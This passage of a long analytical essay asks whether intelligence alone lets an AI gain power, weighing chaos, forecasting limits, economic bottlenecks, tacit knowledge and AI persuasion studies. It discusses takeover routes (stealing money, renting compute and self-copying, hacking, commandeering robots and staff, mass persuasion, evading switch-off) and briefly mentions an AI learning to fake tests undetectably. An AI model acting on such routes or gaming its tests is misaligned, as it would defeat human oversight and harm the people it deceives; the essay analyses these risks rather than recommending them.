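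AI Impacts also objects that chaos does not make the best possible performance easy to reach. Discovering the rules of thumb that work in an unpredictable business can still take a lot of skill, although each further gain in intelligence helps less. AI Impacts concludes that the gap between humans and a superintelligence may be smaller than people assume, but that Barak and Edelman have not shown it to be close to zero. People are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable, and a superintelligence could do much better at them.

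When Barak and Edelman's essay appeared on LessWrong, a reader named Vanessa argued that chaos theory describes systems that stay within bounds, as the weather does. Wealth and technology have no such bounds on any scale that matters here. One of the essay's authors replied that a forecaster can split such a system into a steady trend, which a simple rule predicts well, and fluctuations that over the long run are just noise. This works for a forecaster, but it does less to answer the worry about power, because gains in wealth can build on each other. If consistently making slightly better decisions lets one firm grow 3 per cent a year while its equally large rival grows 2 per cent, the first will be over 60 per cent larger after 50 years, even if neither could forecast more than a few months ahead.

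Other readers doubted that a takeover would need long-range planning at all. They argued that an AI that could not out-plan humans over decades could instead do something simple at which it excelled, such as breaking into computer networks and leaving copies of itself there. Barak and Edelman accept that AI may surpass people at hacking, but they expect humans to use AI tools to build software with mathematically proven security, which would make such attacks harder. The dispute is then about whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, which chaos theory can't settle.

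Short-term and long-term work are also hard to separate. A reader of Barak's blog gave the example of Richard Hamilton, who outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about the shapes of three-dimensional spaces, long before Grigori Perelman made it work. The reader added that many companies plan no further ahead than the next quarter.

The human side of the contest also depends on its tools being reliable. If developers reward an AI for code that seems to work, and later penalise it whenever they discover that it faked a test, it may learn not to cheat, or to cheat only in ways they will never discover. On the other hand, people might trust a firm run by a human with AI advisers more readily than one run by an AI, and power depends heavily on trust.

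### How far ahead people can forecast

Tetlock's research tests more directly how much ability helps with prediction. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades. On average they did worse than simple rules, such as assuming recent trends would continue. Their accuracy fell towards chance for events five years away.

He and the psychologist Barbara Mellers then led the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence agencies funded from 2011 to 2015. Volunteers gave probabilities for events such as elections and border clashes, most of them less than a year away, and could revise them as news came in. In a 2015 analysis of 743 participants and more than 150,000 forecasts, Mellers and colleagues found that people were more accurate if they scored higher on tests of reasoning and political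 knowledge, had some training in probability, worked in teams or updated their forecasts often.

Each year the project picked the most accurate 2 per cent of its volunteers and called them superforecasters. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that they were more accurate 300 days ahead than ordinary forecasters were 100 days ahead. This large advantage fits Barak and Edelman's Goldilocks zone well, but intelligence wasn't the only cause. Superforecasters were clever but not geniuses, and they worked in teams with each other and put a lot of time into the questions.

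How quickly accuracy falls depends on the subject. In a 2023 paper, Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997, looking up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than non-specialists at judging which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to national borders. A nuclear programme takes years to build and leaves traces, whereas borders can change suddenly, as they did when the Soviet Union collapsed.

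In the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results Matthew Salganik and colleagues published in 2020, 160 teams analysed the same data in different ways to predict six outcomes for families when the child was 15, including school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The data came from a study that had followed thousands of American children since birth and collected nearly 13,000 pieces of information about each family. The best predictions explained only about 20 per cent of the variation in grades and material hardship, and about 5 per cent in the other four outcomes. A simple formula using four pieces of information did almost as well.

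If 160 teams with modern methods can barely improve on a four-variable formula, then more skill in analysing the same data probably won't help much. But the survey may have missed things that mattered, such as a kind teacher or a landlord's debts, so more data on each family might have helped. A superintelligence would face the same limit until it could collect that data. To do so it would need access, which is one of the resources it could do without according to the boldest form of the sufficiency claim.

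### AI and expert forecasters

AI systems have recently caught up with the best human forecasters, or very nearly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) reported that superforecasters were still ahead of every model on ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares the two. By July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically level with them. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models.

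ForecastBench has two types of questions. Some are about data series such as share prices, where an AI can look up a lot of history quickly. On these, 17 AI entries were provisionally ahead of the superforecasters. The others come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and more often need judgement about one-off events. Cassi's system was the first named entry to rank above the superforecasters on these too.

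The comparison is indirect because the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 and the AI systems have since answered different questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a participant who warned that if enough AI systems are tested, one will eventually beat the human score by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is sound. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in the autumn of 2026.

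*The copier line* applies a stricter standard to the market questions. A forecaster who copies the market price shown with each question, which requires no intelligence, scores 70.93 on the benchmark's scale. Superforecasters score 4.67 points higher and Cassi's system scores 5.67 points higher. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none did significantly better after correction for the number of entries tested.

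The forecasting site Metaculus avoids the problem of different questions by giving the same ones to its best human forecasters and to AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. The table also draws on *AI forecasting in 2026* for the statistical tests from the earlier rounds. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well.

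| Round | Bot team's score against the professionals | Were the professionals clearly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

Humans' large lead over bots shrank to almost nothing in about a year, though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer of 2026. Adding more bots did not help, as a team of all 274 scored −12.1. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people on political questions, but he changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). At the time, bots held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest. He works with a company that builds AI forecasters, but the standings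 are public.

These results are evidence against the view that judging world events requires a human ability that machines lack, but they don't yet show that AI can foresee much more than people can. AI systems may be levelling off near the best human scores because little more is predictable, as Barak and Edelman would expect, or they may continue past the human level, as chess programs did in the 1990s. A few more years of results should help show which is happening. But we will learn little from them about forecasts decades ahead, because a benchmark can only score a question once people know the answer.

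### From prediction to control

People regularly control things they cannot predict, so a superintelligence might still be able to gain power even if Barak and Edelman are right that no mind can foresee world events more than a few years ahead.

In Heninger's own example, frequent correction helps a player far more than a near-perfect first shot. A player who can locate the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre and nudge it back on course after every bounce can keep it bouncing for as long as she likes, because the error grows to only half a millimetre before each nudge reduces it. If she can act only after every third bounce, the error reaches 1.25 cm, which is still less than the radius of a disk. If she has to wait for four bounces, it reaches 6.25 cm and she loses the ball. A player with atomic precision who can't correct the ball loses it after 12 bounces.

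Engineers already use this principle to hold hot, turbulent gas in place inside experimental fusion reactors, adjusting magnets thousands of times a second. In 1990 the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed that small, well-timed nudges can keep a chaotic system in a regular pattern. Small nudges are enough because chaotic systems are so sensitive to small changes, which is also why they are hard to forecast. In the 1980s, NASA used very little fuel to send an old spacecraft to a comet by nudging it at points on its path where a small push made a large difference.

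In *Prediction: The Long and the Short of It* (2021), the economists Antony Millner and Daniel Heyen modelled a decision-maker who adapts to a changing environment and pays a cost for each adjustment. They found that accurate short-term forecasts can be much more valuable than long-term ones, even when adjustments are expensive and the distant future is very uncertain. A farmer who chooses a new crop every spring mainly needs to know about the coming season, while someone planting an orchard needs to look further ahead because she can't easily switch crops.

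This weakens Barak and Edelman's argument, because if quick correction can replace foresight, an AI's speed may matter more than its ability to plan. A human chief executive with excellent AI advisers still takes hours or days to approve a change of course. To keep up with an AI that adjusts its plans every minute, the executive's firm might have to let its own AI act without approval, giving up some of the control it wanted to keep.

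But an AI can correct its mistakes only if it can keep watching events and intervening in them, just as a pinball player has to see the ball and hit it. Each intervention is another chance for somebody to notice. An AI that hides and acts once a month has to rely on forecasts a month ahead, while one that runs a company's daily business can correct its mistakes every hour. The reply from control therefore supports the moderate form of the sufficiency claim better than the strongest one.

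An agent can also choose plans that do not depend on anything unpredictable. Professional pinball players catch the ball with the flippers and aim for ramps that return it to them, which keeps it away from the parts of the table where it bounces wildly. AI Impacts describes a common style of AI story with the opposite sort of plan. An AI says something to its keeper, who then uses a slightly different tone of voice with the next person he meets, and this sets off a chain of events that ends with factories making deadly machines. Chaos theory is a strong objection to that plan, but a much weaker objection to a plan to steal money, rent computers and copy oneself onto them.

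Persuasion is a harder case. AI Impacts reports that chaotic activity in nerve cells can become unpredictable in less than a second, so a superintelligence probably couldn't simulate a particular person to find the exact words that would persuade her. But it may not need to if it can ask many people. If one person in a hundred would agree to a request, and each decides independently, an AI that asks 10,000 people can expect between 80 and 120 to agree. It wouldn't know in advance which ones, and any of the others might report it. A plan that needs one particular general to change sides depends much more on chance.

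The AI's opponents cannot predict the distant future either. If neither side can plan ten years ahead, the contest depends on shorter-term skills, and a small advantage in those can add up. But as in poker, a small edge matters little in a single contest, so the more skilful side benefits most from chaos when the struggle is long and it can survive any single defeat. An AI that people could switch off after its first serious mistake would not be in that position.

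People also make the world more predictable by controlling it. City planners try to keep traffic flowing smoothly, and a government worried about hurricanes can stop people building on the coast, which is easier than forecasting storms years ahead. Both rely on powers a newcomer would not have. An AI that already ran the roads or wrote the building rules could remove many of the surprises that might upset its plans, but for now those powers belong to people, who can use them to make an AI's behaviour more predictable.

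## Economics and science: what thinking cannot replace

An agent that can foresee events and correct its mistakes still needs something to act with. An air force needs planes as well as pilots, so hiring more pilots does little good once every plane has one. Amodei uses this example in *Machines of Loving Grace* to argue that people should think about intelligence as economists think about labour or land, by asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. He calls this the marginal returns to intelligence.

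### Amodei's five limits

Amodei imagines an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies that each work 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He thinks it absurd to expect these copies either to transform the world within days or to add very little. He expects five things to limit them.

| Limit | Example |
|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones |
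| Need for data | Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them |
| Complexity | Even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than people can |
| Human constraints | The law requires clinical trials, and people are slow to change their habits |
| Physical law | Nothing travels faster than light |

Amodei expects these limits, except physical law, to loosen with time. An AI might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what scientists now learn from live animals, or speed up the building of a bigger particle accelerator.

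He thinks the returns to intelligence are already high in parts of biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drives more than half of the field's progress, and that such discoveries could come ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. He points out that the same few people often make several of them. He adds that biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. The delay is good evidence that people overlook things they could have worked out. The repeated successes are weaker evidence, because a scientist who has made one great discovery also gets more money and better colleagues for the next.

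In a 2026 interview with the newspaper columnist Ross Douthat, Amodei said that the ceiling on intelligence is extremely high in chess and Go, but that "the real world has a lot of limiters". He doubted that a "Machine God" would be much more effective than 100 million geniuses. But he was talking about AI that works within human society. Some limits, such as laws on clinical trials, would not slow down an AI that ignored them. He also said that an AI with no need to care about humans might go off to Mars and build automated factories there.

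Amodei does not conclude that these limits would keep people safe. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he writes that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to. However, he is describing an AI that already has a data centre and millions of copies of itself, rather than one that starts with almost nothing.

### Whether a better mind needs fewer experiments

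One reply to Amodei is that human scientists' need for experiments is a poor guide to a superintelligence's. Nobody knows how much such a mind could learn from existing data. But no mind, however intelligent, could deduce which enzymes a bacterium has from the known laws of physics alone, even though those laws would fit on a single page and everything in biology obeys them. The answer depends on billions of years of accidents, so even a superintelligence would need observations to find it.

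A superior intelligence might not need many experiments. Suppose only one of 1,000 chemicals kills a parasite. A chemist who tests them one at a time will need about 500 tests on average. A cleverer chemist numbers them from 0 to 999 in binary, which takes ten digits, and makes ten mixtures. The first mixture contains every chemical whose first digit is 1, the second every chemical whose second digit is 1, and so on. The ten results give the digits of the chemical that works, and she can run all ten tests on the same day.

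Suppose a chemist is looking for the one chemical, among more than 512, that kills a parasite, and can test mixtures of them. Without other information, no mind could guarantee finding it with nine yes-or-no tests, because nine tests have only 512 possible sets of results. If existing research let the chemist narrow the list to 16 chemicals, four tests would be enough. Intelligence can therefore save many experiments, but the chemist would still have to wait a month for the answer if the parasite takes a month to die.

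In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2015) used Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, to argue that a mind cannot improve its predictions indefinitely by redesigning itself. It can apply the rule more accurately and more quickly, but after that it needs better data. If two theories give the same probability to everything anyone has observed, the rule leaves their relative odds unchanged, however long the mind thinks. Benthall's conclusion that worries about an intelligence explosion are misplaced goes too far, because the long delay over CRISPR suggests that people are nowhere near making perfect use of their data, and a machine can also collect more.

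Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated how much good judgement speeds up research. Each simulated researcher picks the best available idea with probability β and otherwise picks at random. If a share r of the ideas are useful, the chance of testing a useful one is β + (1 − β)r. If half of all ideas are useful, a brilliant researcher (β = 0.9) finds them only 1.7 times as fast as an ordinary one (β = 0.1). If one idea in a hundred is useful, the advantage rises to 8.3 times, and for these two researchers it cannot exceed nine.

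Slow tests hold back even a perfect judge of ideas. In Luuk's simulations, a brilliant researcher who always chose the best idea finished in 9.4 units of time when tests were quick, but needed 902 when each test took a hundred times as long. Waiting for permission also slowed the brilliant researcher more than the ordinary one, who already spent so much time on bad ideas that the wait made less difference. When some of the quick tests required permission, the brilliant researcher's advantage fell from 8.6 times to 2.8 times.

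The ninefold limit comes from Luuk's choice of 0.1 for an ordinary researcher. Against one who chose almost entirely at random, the advantage reached 82-fold. The simulated researchers also could not design a test that settles many questions at once, as the chemist with ten mixtures did. The result about waiting is more general, since good judgement does not make a slow test run faster.

### How a bottleneck caps output

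Economists describe bottlenecks with a production function, a formula that gives output for any combination of inputs. Let I be the amount of thinking and X the amount of everything else, such as equipment, materials and experiments. With equal weights on the two, a common formula is

Y = (½I^ρ + ½X^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and the formula becomes Y = 2IX/(I + X). When both inputs are 1, output is also 1. From there, doubling the thinking alone raises output by a third, multiplying it by ten raises output by 82 per cent, and no amount of thinking can more than double output.

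The ceiling depends heavily on σ. When σ is below 1, the ceiling is 2^(σ/(1 − σ)) times the original output, and when σ is 1 or above there is no ceiling. The table gives output as a multiple of its starting level, with X held fixed.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the thinking | With 100 times | With unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5 |
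| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No ceiling |

If the elasticity is slightly below 1, the ceiling on output is so high that it may hardly matter. At 0.5, the ceiling matters a great deal, especially for an agent that starts with little. Suppose an AI has a thousandth of its rival's equipment and materials. At an elasticity of 0.5, it can never produce more than a five-hundredth of what the rival does, however well it thinks. It could match the rival's output with about four times the rival's thinking if the elasticity were 2.

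At that higher elasticity, the agent could match the rival with no equipment or materials. That is nearly true for proving theorems but clearly false for growing wheat. Whether intelligence is enough to gain power therefore depends on which tasks the agent has to do, so no single elasticity can settle the question.

*(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) applies this reasoning to a whole economy. It separates work that people can do remotely from work that needs a physical presence, and assumes that neither can easily replace the other. AI could write better lessons, for instance, but a school would still need classrooms and teachers to make good use of them. On this assumption, the benefits of more intelligence level off no matter how fast AI improves. But if the two kinds of work can easily replace each other, output can keep growing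 even though physical production stays the same.

Kording and Marinescu take their elasticity from studies of labour and capital in manufacturing, so applying it to AI is a guess. They also cite the plateau in Swedish test scores among top earners as evidence that returns to intelligence diminish, but Terviö found no such plateau in Finland. They are more convincing when they say that economists and AI researchers disagree largely because they assume different elasticities, which could be measured.

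### Estimates for AI research

Researchers have tried to measure the elasticity for AI research, where it affects how far AI could improve by working on its own software. AI research needs both ideas and powerful computers to test them. Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run.

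Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes an argument from the research group Epoch AI. One study estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7, and Epoch argued that with a figure that low, any acceleration from software alone would die out. Epoch also said it knew of no good estimate for AI research, which may be very different from manufacturing.

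*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily computing can replace researchers. Computing has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If it can easily replace them, companies should have responded by buying far more computing per employee. The paper looks for this response at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. It estimates an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which implies that a fixed supply of computing would not put a ceiling on research output.

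But AI models have also grown, so a full-size experiment now takes much more computing power than it used to. When Whitfill and Wu counted how many such experiments a company could run, instead of its raw computing power, their estimate of the elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments. Which estimate is closer to the truth depends largely on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

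The data can't settle this. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They lacked figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing a company used to train its models. When they calculated computing prices differently, their estimate fell from 2.58, which implies no ceiling, to 0.89, which implies one.

Work published since then has not produced a better figure. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call the 2025 findings inconclusive and offer no new estimate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes an elasticity below 1, but this elasticity measures how easily one research task can replace another. The model deliberately leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments.

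Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much more research a company gets done when its AI improves by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many tests. They find that AI progress would keep accelerating by itself if each point added at least 15 per cent. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive over a period in which the company's models gained 16 points, which is about 9 per cent a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers exaggerated, but also that the gain per point is rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

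The 9 per cent figure measures how much AI helps now, but it doesn't show whether that help will reach a ceiling. To find out, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing, which would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing or both.

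Some forecasts of very fast progress depend on a more favourable assumption. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives thinking a weight of 0.7 in research, because labour accounts for about 70 per cent of American spending on research and development. Ten times the thinking then produces about five times the research effort, and adding more thinking continues to raise research effort without limit. But the formula assumes that the elasticity of substitution between thinking and other inputs is exactly 1, and the share of spending on human labour today is weak evidence of what would happen if thinking became a thousand times more plentiful.

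More research effort may also produce less progress than expected. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that a second identical factory makes as many goods as the first, while a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing. A million copies of an AI would have to divide up the research well to avoid such duplication.

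### Unwritten and scattered knowledge

Some of what an agent needs to know is not in any database. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that an economy depends on "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a shopkeeper's sense of which customers pay late. Central planners fail, he argued, because they cannot gather what millions of people know. Much of this knowledge changes daily, and people often could not write it down if asked. A superintelligent planner would reason better about the facts it had, but it would not know which customers pay late unless somebody told it or it watched the shop.

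Technical skill can be just as hard to write down. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. None succeeded from written instructions alone. Their researchers had to spend time with people who had already built the laser.

The chipmaker TSMC, which Ball gives as an example of an organisation with hidden knowledge, had a similar problem when it built a factory in Arizona. It brought in experienced technicians from Taiwan, and in 2023 it postponed the start of production by a year because it could not find enough skilled workers. The factory was making chips in volume by early 2025. Evidently the knowledge could be transferred to another country, but this took years even with TSMC's full cooperation.

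Experts can make a process work without fully knowing why it works. The United States stopped making a secret material for nuclear warheads, code-named Fogbank, and later struggled to make it again from its old records. Scientists eventually found that the material needed an impurity that had been present in the original ingredients. The original workers had not known this, and the new factory was carefully removing the impurity. Solving the problem took intelligence, but also a working factory and several years of tests.

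Francis Heylighen, who studies complex systems at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, made a broader version of this argument in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (August 2026). He accepts that more computing power greatly improves performance at chess, coding and proving theorems, but expects it to help less and less with societies, markets and other people, because reliable information is limited. For example, crime figures can show roughly where and when crimes are likely, but no mind could use them to predict exactly who will commit which crime and when. Gathering better information requires using instruments out in the world, and Heylighen thinks no AI could do this without people.

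He is probably right about predicting individual crimes, but a would-be ruler doesn't need to do that. Police keep order in cities without knowing who will commit the next theft. His claim about instruments holds only while people control all of them. An AI working inside thousands of firms could learn their unwritten habits on the job, as an apprentice does, and would see far more of them than any human apprentice.

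Heylighen also argues that an AI could never overcome every obstacle, because it would have too many possibilities to consider. His example is chess, which has more possible sequences of moves than the universe has particles. But chess engines beat grandmasters while examining only a tiny fraction of those sequences, and an AI seeking power would likewise need only a plan good enough to succeed.

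### Mathematics and biology in 2026

Mathematics needs very little besides thought. A mathematician can work without a laboratory or anyone's permission, and a computer can check a proof written out in full detail. In October 2026 AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and in November it proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859.

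In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 copies of its Claude model had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. As of early October, nobody knew what the system did, according to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had done doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said the finding was essentially the same as unpublished work that a team there had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying but suspected that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

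The contrast fits Amodei's account well. The AI could search the databases in less than a day because other people had already collected the DNA. Finding out what an enzyme does usually means making it and testing it in living cells, and the cells grow at the same rate however intelligent the scientist is. Cunningham and colleagues had suggested in September that AI might solve long-standing puzzles in mathematics while progress in messier fields stayed slow.

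But a few weeks is too short a time to judge progress in biology. Scientists first described CRISPR sequences in 1987 and did not show their function by experiment until 2007. AI would be very fast if it worked out the function of the new system within a year or two. The comparison also uses two of the most famous problems in mathematics and computer science but only a single finding in biology, and nobody chose these examples to be representative.

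Training may also explain part of the difference. Developers can give an AI millions of mathematical problems and check its answers automatically, but they have no easy way to mark millions of biology experiments. Besides depending less on other inputs in mathematics, AI may therefore also be better at reasoning about it. If so, better training could narrow the gap between the fields even if experiments stayed slow.

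Neither result gave an AI any power over people, but they suggest which parts of a takeover would be easiest. Looking for flaws in software is a bit like mathematics, because a computer shows almost at once whether an attack works, while building factories is more like biology. Luuk accepts that slow tests and the need for permission are weak protection where everything happens on computers. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a route to power that begins there, with an AI using an internet connection to acquire what it lacks.

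### Whether intelligence can get what it lacks

A bottleneck stops a clever agent only while the agent can't get more of the scarce input. The agent could buy the input, make it or use somebody else's.

Money and permission sped up Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine far more than faster thinking could have. Moderna settled on the design in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and American regulators authorised the vaccine eleven months later. A superintelligence that produced the same design instantly would have saved two days. New vaccines had usually taken many years. This one was quicker partly because governments paid for manufacturing before they knew whether it worked, and because 30,000 volunteers joined the main trial. An AI without money or permission would first have to earn the money, perhaps by running a business, and it could not simply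 buy a regulator's approval or the trust of 30,000 people.

Building the scarce input takes longer, but growth can compound. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that rapid advances in technology will cause an "industrial explosion", a fast and sustained expansion of industry. Suppose an AI controls one millionth as much industry as humans do, and doubles it every year while theirs stays the same. It catches up in 20 years. If it starts with a thousandth, it catches up in ten. If it can double its industry every month, it catches up in 20 months even when it starts with a millionth.

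On this calculation, a poor start delays the AI but does not defeat it. The weak point is the assumption that human industry does not grow. If people's own AI-run factories double just as quickly, the AI never catches up. The AI's factories would also be hard to hide for 20 years, and they would need chips from plants that take years to build.

An AI's quickest option is to use what other people own. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, Amodei thinks an AI without a body could take control of existing robots or act through people. An AI that directs a laboratory's staff can immediately use their equipment and unwritten skills.

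The production function gives a rough idea of how much the AI would have to borrow. At an elasticity of 0.5, an AI with a hundred times its rival's thinking needs slightly more than half of the rival's other inputs to produce as much, and even unlimited thinking would not reduce that below half. At higher elasticities it could need much less, and for a purely digital task it might need only a few computers.

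If an AI borrows the inputs it needs, their owners can take them back. A laboratory can stop following the AI's instructions as soon as it becomes suspicious, and a company can cut off the AI's access to its robots. Cutting off access becomes harder once the company depends on the AI to run its warehouses and no longer employs the people who used to run them.

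## Studies of AI systems: persuasion, money and access

An AI that needs other people's equipment or staff has to persuade those people, pay them, or gain access without their permission. Researchers and companies have tested AI systems on all three. None of these systems is a superintelligence, but some are much more capable than others, so we can check whether the more capable ones have obtained more influence, money or access.

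### Doubts about persuasion

Barak and Edelman are sceptical about social manipulation, one of the six superpowers Bostrom describes. They write that anyone who has tried to get a bone from a dog or a toy from a child knows that a large advantage in intelligence soon stops helping.

People can get a bone from a dog, usually by offering it meat or by having trained it beforehand. Both methods take resources or time, which supports Barak and Edelman's argument. But people, unlike dogs, can follow an argument, which gives a cleverer mind another way to influence them.

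AI Impacts has a different reason for doubt, which is that chaos in the brain might prevent a superintelligence from simulating the person it wants to persuade. It would then have to rely on rules of thumb about people, as we do. The group thinks the limit on manipulation may be fairly low and suggests checking this by looking at how well humans can brainwash each other, though it had not done so itself. Experiments with real conversations are a better check because they don't depend on any theory of the brain.

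### What makes an AI persuasive

The largest experiments are in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In them, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. Before and after the conversation, they rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. A model's effect is the difference, in points, between the average rating of the people it tried to persuade and that of a control group.

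| Change to the AI | Gain in persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power in initial training | 1.6 |
| A hundred times the computing power in initial training | 3.2 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, of about the same size | 3.5 |
| Sending the most promising of at least 12 possible replies (open models only) | 2.3 |
| Telling the AI to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
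| Giving the AI information about the person | 0.4 |

Larger models were more persuasive, but not by much. A typical conversation moved opinions by about 9 points. If each tenfold increase in computing power adds 1.6 points, gaining another 10 points through size alone would take about two million times as much computing power. Nobody knows whether the pattern would hold that far. Still, persuasion seems to rise slowly with the general ability that comes from size.

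Specialised training achieved the same gains with fewer resources. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a second model to predict which reply would change someone's mind the most. This raised the persuasive effect of a language model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. An AI can therefore be very persuasive without being very intelligent in other ways. This is evidence against the idea that persuasiveness comes automatically with intelligence, but a superintelligence could presumably train itself in the same way if it had enough conversations to learn from.

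The most persuasive models made the most factual claims per conversation. When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise, but the share that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. Telling another model to make up information did not make it more persuasive, so the errors seem to be a side effect of making so many claims rather than the reason people changed their minds.

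Newer models may be more persuasive than earlier ones. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that models from late 2025 outperformed real campaign advertisements, which earlier models had only matched. It also found that telling models to use facts made some more persuasive but not others, so the best technique may change from one generation to the next.

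### AI against human persuaders

Campaign advertisements are easy for AI to outperform because they can't respond to a viewer's objections. Studies comparing AI with human persuaders disagree about which is more persuasive, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes much of the disagreement to differences in context. Many studies also gave the human persuaders little reason to try hard.

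In the main experiment of *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), which involved 1,242 people, some participants took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. A persuader, either another participant or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued by text for one of the two answers. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose that answer. The persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

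Quiz takers went along with Claude 67.5 per cent of the time and with human persuaders 59.9 per cent. When the persuader argued for the wrong answer, the figures were 45.7 and 35.4 per cent. Compared with people who took the quiz alone, quiz takers got 15.1 percentage points fewer answers right when Claude argued for the wrong answer, about twice the 7.8-point drop when a human did.

Claude's lead over the human persuaders began at about 13 points and shrank by about one point with each question, mainly because people became harder to mislead. Quiz takers who stayed confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one followed its advice 60.5 per cent of the time afterwards, down from 72.6. There was no such drop among those who saw through a human persuader. An AI that needs somebody's cooperation for months would therefore have to be more careful about lying than one that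 needs a single answer. In a follow-up experiment, DeepSeek v3 had no significant overall lead over the human persuaders from the first experiment.

The quiz takers' opponents were ordinary people offered a small bonus. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) looked for the best human persuaders and offered the top performers up to £1,000. They ran 18,978 conversations, mostly about British policy issues. The debaters chose the issues and had three weeks to prepare.

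| Human persuaders | Change in the other person's opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| The best of 1,154 people in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's opinion, and what the AI would have written instead. They improved by about one point, which could easily be chance, and were still 4.1 points behind the AI. Of the 275 people whose results the researchers estimated individually in the first two experiments, none beat the AI's average by more than chance would explain.

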